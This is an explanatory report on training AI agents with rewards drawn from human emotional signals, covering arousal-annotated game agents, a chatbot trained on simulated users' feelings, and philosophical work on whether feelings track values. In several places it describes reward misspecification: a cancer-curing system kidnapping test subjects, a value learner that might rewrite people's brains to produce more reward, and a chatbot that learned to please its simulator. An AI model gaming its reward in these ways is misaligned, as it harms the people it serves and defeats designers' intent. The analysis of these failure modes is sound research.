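# Learning reward functions from human emotional signals, and the problems of normalising them

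## What does it mean to train an AI on human feelings?

An AI system can learn from how people feel. A person rates their own emotion, smiles or frowns at a camera, or wears a sensor on the skin or the head. Software turns this signal into a number, and the system learns to behave in ways that make the number larger. The idea belongs partly to affective computing, the branch of computer science that measures and models emotion, and partly to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers have tried it on game-playing programs and simulated robots, and lately on chatbots.

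The learning method is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, built an agent to play Endless, a simple arcade game. A runner moves steadily to the right along two lanes, and the player switches lanes to collect coins and dodges obstacles or strikes them away. The state, which is the agent's description of its situation, had eight entries, two for the runner's lane and six for what lay near, further off and far away in each lane. The action was one of six moves, such as going up, or going up and striking. After each action the agent received a reward, a number based here on the game score, which drops by ten points with every collision. Training searches for a good policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

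A good policy takes account of later rewards as well as the next one. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) uses the standard formula, in which the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a ten-point penalty for a collision three steps ahead counts as about 7.3 points now, so changing lanes early can be worthwhile. The formula doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. If designers replace the game score with a number for how excited human players were at a similar point, the same algorithm will steer towards exciting points.

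### Why look for rewards in people

Most tasks, unlike games, do not come with a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want done. Writing the goal by hand easily goes wrong. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) gives the example of a very capable system with the goal of curing cancer, which does not exclude kidnapping people to experiment on. He compares the difficulty to recognising cats. Nobody can write a criterion that picks out the cats in a video, but a program can learn to find them from labelled examples. Perhaps a program could learn what people value in a similar way, which is the idea behind value learning. LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who argued against relying on simple reinforcement learning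 for this.

In Leike and colleagues' approach to reinforcement learning, a reward model first learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent then learns how to achieve it. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Training on feelings takes the second assumption further, because people only have to react to an outcome, not judge it.

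Feelings might also reveal values that people's behaviour doesn't. Most value learning infers values from behaviour, but as de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about a great deal that their actions never get the chance to show. He proposes inferring values from other values. Bill Hibbard suggested using feelings in 2001. He proposed training a system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to bring about many such emotions. Soares describes this scheme in order to reject it.

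Training an agent on human feelings does not give it feelings. A separate line of research builds agents with simulated emotions, and Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 papers on it. Designers derive something like fear or joy from the agent's own learning process, for instance from its estimate of future reward, and use it to speed up learning or to show people what state the agent is in. The survey excludes human emotion used as a teaching signal, calling it "clearly distinct", and in 2017 Moerland and colleagues still thought it an open question whether emotions would be a viable channel for feedback. The distinction has since become a little less clear. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a newer survey, discusses agents whose emotion-like behaviour arises when low energy threatens their task. The same passage says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chatbots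 on people's judgements, draws on emotional cues in human approval. The Go-Blend paper also describes agents that "feel" as a human would, although its agent only has a number from a player's rating.

### Valence, arousal and the annotation trace

Most of this work describes emotion with two quantities. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Combining them gives four regions, which *The Confrustion Constellation* labels happy (pleasant, high arousal), anxious (unpleasant, high arousal), sad (unpleasant, low arousal) and content (pleasant, low arousal).

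The game experiments mostly use arousal alone, which has little to do with liking. The instructions to raters in *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022) define arousal as the intensity of play "no matter whether you like the game or not", and count both tension and exhilaration as high arousal and both boredom and relaxation as low. A reward built on arousal therefore cannot distinguish a player who feels dread from one who is delighted.

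An annotation trace records one such quantity moment by moment. The game experiments use traces from *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021), which has annotations from 124 people, collected online. Each participant played nine short games for two minutes each. After each game, they watched a recording of their play and moved a cursor up or down as their remembered arousal rose or fell, because rating while playing would have demanded too much attention. The cursor had no upper or lower limit, so players could always mark a later moment as more intense than any before it.

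People can rate their own emotions (first-person annotation), or observers can rate somebody else's, usually from video (third-person annotation). According to Melhart and colleagues, the person who had the experience knows best how it felt, but outside raters are better at labelling visible signs of emotion, because several of them can rate the same footage and compare their ratings. Either kind of rating may be a category ("happy"), an amount ("frustration is 0.8") or only an order ("more tense than a moment ago"). Which of these the data can support matters a lot later.

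### Four kinds of signal

Affective signals come from ratings, expressions, bodily responses and brain responses. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback by how deliberately people give it. Explicit feedback is instruction, demonstration or a stated preference. Implicit feedback comes from gestures, faces and tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback comes from signals in the body or brain. Emotion ratings don't fit neatly into this scheme, because people give them deliberately but they describe the person's feelings and don't directly measure how well the agent did.

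People show expressions without effort. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) describes a robot opponent that classifies the user's face as angry, happy or neutral. The robot's state includes this classification, the course of the game and a yes-or-no measure of bodily arousal, and its reward combines a game score with a score for the user's emotion. The robot therefore uses emotion both as information about its situation and as part of the reward it learns from. Many systems use emotion only as information, and they are outside the subject of this report.

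A person's heart rate and skin conductance, which varies with sweating, change when something tense or exciting happens. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) describes StartleMart, a game for patients with post-traumatic stress in which the patient's skin conductance determines which stressful sights and sounds the game presents. The paper also notes that sensors are often intrusive, the signals are noisy, and few players have the equipment at home.

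Santaniello and colleagues value brain signals partly because they require no movement or speech, so people with motor or speech impairments could take part. Most earlier studies used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, to detect the response that follows when a person notices an error. Santaniello's team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures changes in blood flow that are slower than electrical activity but can be located more precisely. Either signal is an emotion only in a loose sense. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the broadest proposal so far but reports no experiment. It proposes training large general-purpose models with the brain's value signals as expressions of preference and signs of negative emotion as penalties.

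### From a person to a reward

Turning any emotional signal into a reward takes roughly the same five steps, and each step relies on an assumption that the next step also depends on.

1. Record people in the relevant situations. AGAIN logged the state of each game about four times a second while people played. The designer assumes that these people can stand in for those the system will serve, and that they passed through situations like the ones the agent will meet. In AGAIN, 82% of participants came from the United States, and all had bought video games before.

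2. Label or decode the emotion. With ratings, the assumption is that people understood the question and reported what they felt. Some did not: when Melhart and colleagues looked at the atypical traces their cleaning procedure had removed, most of those raters had marked good and bad events instead of high and low arousal. Decoding a sensor brings in a further assumption about what the decoder learned to detect. Santaniello's decoder learned from labels for how close the robot's action was to the best one. Her team concedes that such labels may not reflect the participant's true judgement.

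3. Put the labels on a common scale. One player's cursor may range over 40 units and another's over 400, so researchers rescale every session separately, often so that its lowest point becomes 0 and its highest 1. This treats each person's peak as equal to everybody else's, including the peak of someone who was mildly bored throughout.

4. Link the labels to the agent's situations. An agent playing a racing game has no arousal to report, so the program must borrow some. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, described each moment of a rally-driving game with 32 features, such as speed and collisions, found the five human moments closest to the agent's, and averaged their arousal values, giving closer moments more weight. Moments that look alike on those 32 features have to feel alike, or the borrowed value means little. A driver who has just recovered from a crash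 and one who has cruised for a minute may share a speed and a position.

5. Train the agent on the resulting number. Here the assumption is that the number goes on tracking what the designers want when an algorithm searches hard for behaviour that raises it. The data from the earlier steps cannot establish this, because they describe what people did, and the agent may do something else.

Designs differ most in how they carry out the last two steps.

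### Looking up or predicting, matching or maximising

In the fourth step, a program can either look up human annotations or predict them. The 2021 Go-Blend agent used lookup. At each point, the program searched the recordings for the human moment most like the agent's and used that player's arousal value directly. Researchers can instead train a surrogate model on the recordings beforehand and use its predictions for the reward. A lookup can only return what some person reported, though the nearest report may come from a rather different moment, while a surrogate produces a number for any situation, even an unfamiliar one. Barthet and colleagues thought surrogates "often inexact" but possibly useful where human data are scarce.

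Some systems fall in between. *Affectively Framework* (Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues, 2024) uses the five most similar human transitions between three-second windows to compute a weighted vote, which is 0 if arousal fell in all five and 1 if it rose in all five. The vote is computed directly from annotations, but a value such as 0.7 combines several of them and is not a rating that any player gave.

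Some methods train without human annotators. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot on the feelings of simulated users. A second language model plays a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Training raised the chatbot's result on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The test also uses simulated users, by default played by the same model as in training, so the gain shows that the chatbot learned to please the simulator. To link the simulator to real people, Wang and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that its scores correlate with established psychological questionnaires. *PERM* (2026) similarly rewards a language model based on a prediction of how positively a person seeking support would take its reply.

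The other choice is whether the agent should match a human pattern of emotion or maximise a feeling. *Play with Emotion* used the average arousal trace of 27 expert players as the target. It calculated similarity at each moment as (1 − |h − t|)², where h is the arousal value borrowed for the agent and t is the target. Suppose the experts averaged 0.4 at some bend in the track. An agent at 0.45 would score about 0.90 there, and an agent at 0.9 would score 0.25, because overshooting the target lowers the score as much as falling short by the same amount. A reward for high arousal would instead give the second agent the higher score.

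The Affectively agents earn reward for every transition likely to raise arousal, so they are maximising it. RLVER's chatbot also maximises an emotional signal. The same methods can be used to make emotion follow a chosen pattern instead. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024), programs that design racetracks receive a target arousal trace to produce in a simulated driver. One target keeps rising, which amounts to maximising arousal. Another rises for a third of the track, falls for a third and rises again, which is closer to how a designer might pace a race.

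Training an AI to match a recorded pattern of feeling assumes that the pattern is worth reproducing, which is a small assumption for expert drivers on a familiar track. Training it to maximise a feeling requires a larger assumption, that more of the feeling is always better, no matter who has it or how much they already have.

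## Are feelings good evidence of what people value?

A reward computed from feelings can help with value learning only if feelings depend in some regular way on what people value. If they do, using feelings as evidence has practical advantages. Most people find it harder to fake a blush or a racing heart than an answer on a questionnaire. A camera or a wristband can record reactions cheaply all day without interrupting anybody. Infants, and adults who have lost their speech, react to what happens to them even though they cannot state a preference. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) suggests, as one part of value learning, modelling what people find pleasant and how stimuli affect their emotional valence.

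People's reactions can reveal something that their reports miss. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. Yet after happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than after neutral ones, and after angry faces they poured, drank and offered less. But because the reaction came from a face and changed what people would pay for a drink, a system that detected it could easily attribute it to the wrong thing.

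### Values as concepts with feelings attached

The theoretical argument is that feelings are closer to the source of people's values than choices are. The essay *Emotions = Reward Functions* makes the boldest version of this argument. It argues that innate emotional responses direct what an infant learns to pursue. Adults may base new values on older values and on knowledge, but their first values came from emotion, so all their later values indirectly did too. The essay is intended as a conversation starter, and its author had looked for evidence from brain-lesion patients but found the results inconclusive.

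Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, develops a more careful version, starting from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there onwards, so a runner in a lane with coins ahead is in a valuable state before collecting any. Sotala suggests that the human brain does something similar by grouping situations that have led to reward into concepts. Each concept acquires a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which at least partly encodes its value. On this account, human values are concepts of this kind, which people have come to prize for their own sake.

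Sotala's evidence is that feelings behave much as a value function would. They change with the state of the body. For example, rats normally dislike very salty water but start to like it when they are short of salt. Feelings also spread backwards from an event to whatever tends to precede it. Someone with a fear of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest one. A learning algorithm passes value back from a state to earlier states in the same way. These similarities make the theory plausible but don't establish it, and Sotala concedes that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

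Sotala prefers this to the economist's notion of preference, which ignores whatever happens between a situation and a choice. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, although they understand the rule. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes that they were unhappy with the result, which would have corrected the observer's mistake.

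A value learner built on Sotala's account would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find life under those conditions. Sotala recognises that such a system might rewrite the person's brain to produce more reward. He proposes that it evaluate its plans with the same map, so that it would not be allowed to alter people in ways their present values reject.

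If feelings encode expected future reward, they mix up what people want for itself with what they want as a means, a difficulty Sotala doesn't address. A traveller feels relief on getting the last ticket for a train, but a system that took this relief as its goal might go on buying tickets. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study this confusion mathematically. They assume a person who judges states by their value, and a standard algorithm that treats those judgements as information about reward. In a simple example, they prove that the policy which looks best by the learned reward earns a true reward of −1, and they conclude that even slight confusion of means and ends can do severe damage. The theorem concerns a constructed example and human judgements in general, so it doesn't show how often emotional signals would fail like this, but it suggests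 that reading the brain's value function accurately would not be enough.

### Telling bias from value

Feelings could instead help a system interpret behaviour. An observer can model a person as a planner, p, which turns a reward function, R, into behaviour. Suppose somebody always orders salad. They may like salad and plan well, or they may hate it and plan so badly that they always pick what they like least. Both pairs of p and R produce the same orders, so the observer cannot tell them apart however many orders they see. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, argued that machine learning therefore cannot infer both people's biases and their rewards without further assumptions.

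People infer what others value every day, and in *Normative assumptions* Armstrong asks what assumptions they make when they do. He compares three cases in which a buyer changes an offer for a product. The first is anchoring, in which the buyer offers less after hearing an irrelevant low number and more after hearing a high one. Nearly everyone calls this a bias. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, who then offers less or more. In the third, the buyer also knows that the exchange and the offer will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong regards the third response as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere between biased and rational, although the offers could change by the same amount in all three cases. He thinks the difference is that people don't care about a random number heard in a calm classroom, but they do care about being insulted, especially in public.

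Armstrong therefore proposes teaching an AI to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before letting it learn from their answers to questions about values. The AI would use emotions as evidence of which behaviour reflects a value, not as something to maximise. Armstrong admits that the emotion labels are human answers too, and he gives reasons to suspect that this order of training would be more stable, but no experiment. One reader of the essay added that a person who simply enjoyed anchoring on numbers might happily pay for the experience, in which case it would not be a bias. Knowing what the person felt might show whether it was one, which their behaviour alone could not.

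### Would a rewarding life be a good life?

Sotala and Armstrong use feelings in different ways, which raises the question of what exactly an AI should learn when it learns what people value. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), distinguishes four ways of treating something as valuable:

- choosing it, or being disposed to choose it;
- holding an attitude towards it, such as a desire, an intention or a belief that it is good;
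- representing it as valuable below the level of conscious thought, as in the learned action and outcome values of reinforcement learning, where Butlin places Sotala's proposal;
- being disposed to treat it as valuable in thinking and learning, which includes dispositions to take pleasure in things and, most importantly for his argument, reward functions.

The four need not agree. A smoker may choose a cigarette, want to give up, and take little pleasure in smoking it.

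Butlin judges each of these possible targets by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Hedonists say it is pleasure, desire-satisfaction theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists name several separate goods. Butlin uses such a list as a rough check. It includes experiential goods (such as pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience), social goods (such as friendship and virtue) and what philosophers call perfectionist goods (such as knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play). A target that neglects much of the list is suspect. Few people would object to the check itself, because, as Gabriel notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the most widespread accounts of well-being include more than subjective experience.

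Later work has proposed the target that Butlin assesses, the human reward function. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) defines a kind machine as one motivated to maximise the reward functions of everyone it knows, summed over people and discounted over time. A related paper, *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024), gives the reason: human reward functions already include motives for autonomy and freedom, which a designer might otherwise overlook.

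Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value when they learn what to value. A normal human reward function gives positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. People have to learn to value books, sports or a particular friend. Butlin calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values, because their other values develop from it and depend on circumstances. That inference is open to dispute. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on artificial agents, argues that reward shapes an agent's thinking during training and should not be read as a measure of how good outcomes are. If the same is true of people, innate rewards explain how someone came to love chess, but they are not what that person now cares about.

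Butlin is somewhat optimistic about what a high-reward life would contain. If people can get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships, such a life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Happiness would presumably follow. Knowledge and achievement seem the most likely to be missing, but psychologists have long argued that people learn, explore and play for the sake of it, and one explanation is that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also include acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. The condition about friendship is the weak point, because if a warm voice and attentive replies are enough to trigger social reward, someone could get a great deal of it without having any friends.

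Butlin's first reason for pessimism concerns where the learning agent ends and its environment begins. In textbook diagrams, the agent receives its reward from the environment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this picture is misleading for an animal, because the agent corresponds only to the part of the animal that learns from reward. The part that produces the reward signal is also inside the nervous system, and counts as environment only relative to the part that learns. A meal or praise may trigger the signal, but so may a memory. Butlin concludes that direct brain stimulation could produce a life high in reward with none of the goods on the list.

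The second reason is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is the reward itself, any very pleasant life scores highly, including one of simulated experience. If pleasure is only the signal by which the brain registers reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life need not score highly. This matters for emotional signals because Butlin's argument concerns reward functions, and a record of how pleasant people found things is evidence of their reward functions only if pleasure and reward are closely linked.

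Finally, people may not have a single reward function to find. Many researchers accept that the brain uses several systems to learn values, and each may reward different things. Barto also allows that one organism might contain many learning agents with separate reward signals. Reinforcement learning may even be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case there is no human reward function at all.

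A target that passes Butlin's test may still be bad for other people, because the test covers only whether a life is good for the person who lives it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that designers should align AI with human preferences, and point to sociopaths and sadists. A sadist's pleasure is excellent evidence of what the sadist values, but it doesn't give designers a reason to build an AI that supplies more of it.

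### Where feeling and value part ways

Arousal is the easiest signal to misread as approval. People's hearts pound on a roller coaster and in a car skidding on ice, so an agent that maximises arousal will pursue either kind of moment. Using data only from people who are enjoying themselves would not fully solve the problem. Barto describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's hypothesis that pleasure peaks at a moderate level of novelty, or more generally of what Berlyne called arousal potential. In his view, too little is boring and too much is unpleasant.

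The peak also seems to move. Barto recounts a 1957 experiment in which rats could run in either of two striped loops. As the rats ran, the stripes looked almost constant in one loop and made a changing pattern in the other. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the other, but rats rarely switched the other way. The experimenters' explanation was that familiar stimuli become simpler to an animal, which then looks for something slightly more complex. If players are similar, the level of arousal they enjoyed in their first race is a poor guide to what they will enjoy in their fiftieth.

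We also can't tell from strong motivation alone whether someone is drawn to a thing or afraid of it. Berridge reports that a drug injected at the front of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, made rats eat two to four times as much. The same drug injected at the back made tame rats bite or try to escape. Both effects required dopamine, the chemical messenger that popular accounts associate with pleasure. In bright light and noise, some sites that normally produced appetite produced fear instead. Training AI on brain data would therefore require knowing much more than how active such a region is.

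Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it comes. Wanting, in his technical sense, is a pull towards the reward, often set off by a cue such as the sight of food. It relies on a large dopamine system that is separate from the small brain sites that amplify pleasure. Wanting and liking usually go together, but they can separate in addiction. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, an addict's wanting stays extremely high long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even when the addict recognises the harm. Rats and people have also worked eagerly to switch on electrodes in their own brains. Berridge thinks the electrodes may have produced little pleasure, so the life of brain stimulation that Butlin describes might not be pleasant.

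Sotala gives priority to liking over wanting, on the intuition that wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Addiction supports it, but other cases don't. *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* mentions a footballer who is strongly motivated to play but sometimes feels no pleasure in training. A system that gave weight only to liking would advise him to skip those sessions.

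Some neuroscientists doubt that the split is so deep. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that genes or learning specify a goal once, and that this specification explains both the effort to reach the goal and the emotion on getting it. He argues that it would be wasteful for evolution to specify the two separately. Rolls calls the dissociation "apparent", though he accepts that learned responses to reward cues contribute to addiction. The dispute matters less for value learning, because on either theory an addict's persistent pursuit of a drug is weak evidence that the drug is good for them or that they enjoy it.

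The feelings people report also depend on when they report them. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. *Affective integration in climate change communication* reports that people preferred the longer trial when asked which they would repeat.

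Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 in the first minute and 6 in the extra half-minute. Added up second by second, the pain comes to 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But people seem to remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end. The average pain at those two points is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. An agent that minimised felt pain would therefore choose the short trial, while one that minimised remembered pain would choose the long one.

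The same pattern appears outside pain. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 study in which Kahneman's group had people move a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt during short film clips. The peak and the end of these ratings best predicted how people later judged the whole clip. But *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites work in which the relationship weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, and a study across three national samples in which people judged whole days mostly by their average feeling and largely ignored how the day ended. These findings also concern overall judgements. Players who annotate a recording of their game from moment to moment rely on memory too, but they have the events in front of them, so the cold-water result doesn't show that their traces are wrong. That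 result is a bigger concern for a system that asks for one rating per session, or one that is rewarded only for the final emotion score, like the emotional-support chatbot trained on simulated users.

Neither record is obviously the true one. A designer might trust the felt moments, because the person did suffer for longer. But remembered feelings shape what people choose next, as *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* points out, and some people may care more about having good memories than about the sum of their moments. The preference for the longer trial could be a bias or a value, which is the same kind of question Armstrong raised about anchoring.

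A painful feeling such as grief can be evidence of what a person values. Sotala draws on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events. In this theory, people feel sad when they judge that they have permanently lost something they value. A widow's grief is therefore good evidence that she valued her husband. A reward that simply counts unpleasant feelings as bad would favour making her forget him, and would be higher still if she had never become attached to anyone. The theory also explains why sadness alone doesn't identify what a person has lost. The death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as a loss.

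The most general case is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank, unable to tell that the experience isn't real. Many philosophers judge that a life in the machine would not be a good one, and Butlin concludes that designers should be wary of any target that would give it a high score. Measured valence is such a target, since someone in the machine would smile, relax and report delight. A hedonist can answer that people recoil only because they are attached to the life they know. Even then, the recoil is a feeling that a value learner could use. Sotala's safeguard uses how people feel about entering the machine, whereas an agent trained on a running record of emotion receives only how they feel once inside.

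### Weighing feelings with other evidence

None of these cases shows that feelings are worthless as evidence, and the alternatives have problems too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several problems with preferences, including that they change, that some are antisocial, and that behaviour is an unreliable guide to them. Stated opinions are no more reliable. Berridge cites research in which people who tried to explain their choices made up false reasons, and in which paying attention to a pleasure made it fade. Butlin's later work, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad. If so, a feeling can be wrong about its object and still be useful evidence.

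A system that treated feelings as one kind of evidence would need to estimate how much each signal should change its beliefs about what a person values. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person values something after a signal equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the signal's probability if they value the thing to its probability if they don't. Suppose that smiles accompany 60% of the moments a person values and 20% of those they don't. One smile then triples the odds. If high arousal accompanies 70% of both, the ratio is 1, and no amount of arousal data would change the odds. The ratios will differ between people and settings, since a smile at a friend's joke is different evidence from a smile at a customer's. The system also can't multiply the ratios for a smile and a racing heart as if they were independent, because both may come from the same passing mood.

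It would also have to work out what each feeling was about, so that it did not attribute a reaction to a face to the drink, or interpret grief as a negative judgement of having loved someone. That requires a model of the person's beliefs and circumstances, and a way to ask the person questions. Asking matters most where the signals conflict, as when an addict craves a drug and wants to stop craving it. Sotala's framework can represent the wish to stop as a bad feeling attached to being a drug user, but he admits that it doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes.

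Data will not settle every conflict. Someone has to decide whether how an experience felt at the time should count for more than how it is remembered, and whether a life inside the machine would be good. Armstrong expects that different people and cultures would make these choices very differently.

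## How does an agent learn from emotions that players have annotated?

In the game experiments at the University of Malta, agents learn to reproduce whatever arousal players reported, so the researchers mostly avoid deciding which feelings are worth having. Game studios need testers, and an agent that played like a person, with the same rises and falls in arousal, could try out a new level before any human saw it. Barthet and colleagues called their method Go-Blend because it blends a reward for playing well with a reward for matching human arousal.

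### The recordings

Both main experiments use the AGAIN recordings. Melhart and colleagues built the nine games (three racing games, three shooters and three platform games) and paid each participant ten dollars for a session of about 50 minutes. They discarded 121 of the 1,116 recordings, 69 because their arousal traces differed too much from everyone else's and others because of technical faults or almost no cursor movement. The team assumed that players would have similar experiences because the games are short and put everyone in similar situations. Many of the discarded traces were plainly faulty, but removing traces that differ from the others would also drop a player who really did find the frantic parts dull. The remaining traces therefore probably agree with each other more than the players did.

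Data cleaning left 112 sessions of Endless, the two-lane arcade runner. On average, arousal climbs through the session, which makes sense because the game speeds up every ten seconds, but it seldom changes much from one moment to the next. Melhart and colleagues compared neighbouring three-second windows and ignored any change smaller than a tenth of the player's range. By this measure, arousal rose 559 times, fell 438 times and was unchanged 3,595 times, or 78% of the total.

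### Return, then explore

Go-Blend is a modified version of Go-Explore, an algorithm that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed for games in which rewards are rare or misleading. An ordinary learning agent can forget how to get back to a promising area. It also experiments on the way to a distant place, and one wrong move may stop it from arriving. Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has visited. It stores each situation as a cell, along with the actions that lead there and the rewards collected along the way. In Endless, each cell is the agent's eight-entry description of its situation. Each of the six entries for the surroundings can be empty, an item or an obstacle, so there are at most 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 cells.

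The program picks a cell at random from its archive, reloads the game at that point and tries up to 20 random actions. After each action it checks which cell the new situation belongs to. If the archive doesn't have that cell, the program adds it; otherwise it keeps whichever route to the cell earned more reward. In Endless it repeated this loop 4,000 times and then saved the best route it had found.

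So the reward only determines which routes stay in the archive and plays no part in choosing the next action. The resulting "agent" is only a single recorded sequence of moves, for a version of the game in which the same objects always appear at the same times. Go-Explore has a second phase, which trains an agent to cope when the game varies, but neither Malta study used it.

### The arousal reward

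At each moment i, the arousal reward compares two numbers. The first, h(i), is the arousal that some player reported in the recorded situation most like the agent's. The second, a(i), is the average arousal of all players at that point on the clock, whatever each of them was doing. The reward is one minus the average gap between the two over the n moments so far:

R_a = (1/n) Σ (1 − |h(i) − a(i)|)

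If the gaps at three moments are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average gap is 0.2 and the reward is 0.8. The reward for playing well, R_b, is the game score as a share of the best possible score. A weight λ between 0 and 1 then blends them:

R = λ·R_a + (1 − λ)·R_b

The agent's reward depends only on its score when λ is 0 and only on arousal when λ is 1. Barthet and colleagues ran the agent five times at each of five values of λ, and compared the results with those of human players and an agent that chose its moves at random. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

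| Player | Game score (R_b) | Arousal match (R_a) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (score only) | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.01 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| λ = 1 (arousal only) | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| Random moves | 0.03 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| People | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

The score-only agent beat the average person, and the paper calls its play super-human, but the comparison favoured the agent. People had one two-minute attempt at an unfamiliar game, while the agent could reload a fixed version of it 4,000 times.

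### Why random play did so well

The arousal column has a more serious problem. Random play should have earned a low arousal reward, because random moves have nothing to do with how people play or feel, but it earned 0.75, against 0.77 for people. That difference is only 0.02, compared with 0.67 on game score. An agent can't learn much about feeling like a person from a reward that barely distinguishes human play from random play.

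Training on arousal alone raised the reward to 0.79, and the intervals are far enough apart that the rise was not due to chance. But the average gap only fell from 0.25 to 0.21, about a sixth, and the agent lost most of its game score. No other setting clearly beat random play on arousal. The agent trained only on score did worse than random play, at 0.72.

The trained agent also matched the average trace better than people did, which is possible because an average is smoother than the individual traces. A reward above 0.77 therefore means that the agent is closer to the average than real players are, which makes it a questionable measure of how human the agent is.

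The formula partly explains this. Suppose the average trace stayed at 0.5 and the looked-up values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no relation to the game. The average gap would be 0.25, so the reward would be 0.75. An agent whose looked-up value stayed at 0.5 would get a perfect 1. The real average in Endless rises over time, so the random agent got exactly 0.75 partly by luck. But any reward that averages gaps from a target near the middle of the scale will give high scores to agents that respond to nothing.

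The blended rewards didn't achieve much either. With λ at 0.5, the blended agent earned 0.74 on both parts of the reward and therefore overall, while the score-only agent would have earned about 0.755 under the same blend. With λ at 0.25, the score-only agent would also have earned more, 0.77 to 0.73. With λ at 0.75, the blended agent leads by only 0.005. The intervals are too wide to say that training on the blend did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

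Barthet and colleagues recognised that the task was "overly easy" and offered several explanations:

- Agents reached a high arousal reward early in the game and kept it whatever they did, so they had little reason to explore. Game score builds up over time, so high scores are only possible late in the session. The team had not studied how many new cells each agent found, and so left this as a hypothesis.
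- Endless offers few choices, and the researchers had fixed the order of its obstacles. Every agent therefore met nearly the same situations, and the lookup probably returned a narrow range of arousal values.
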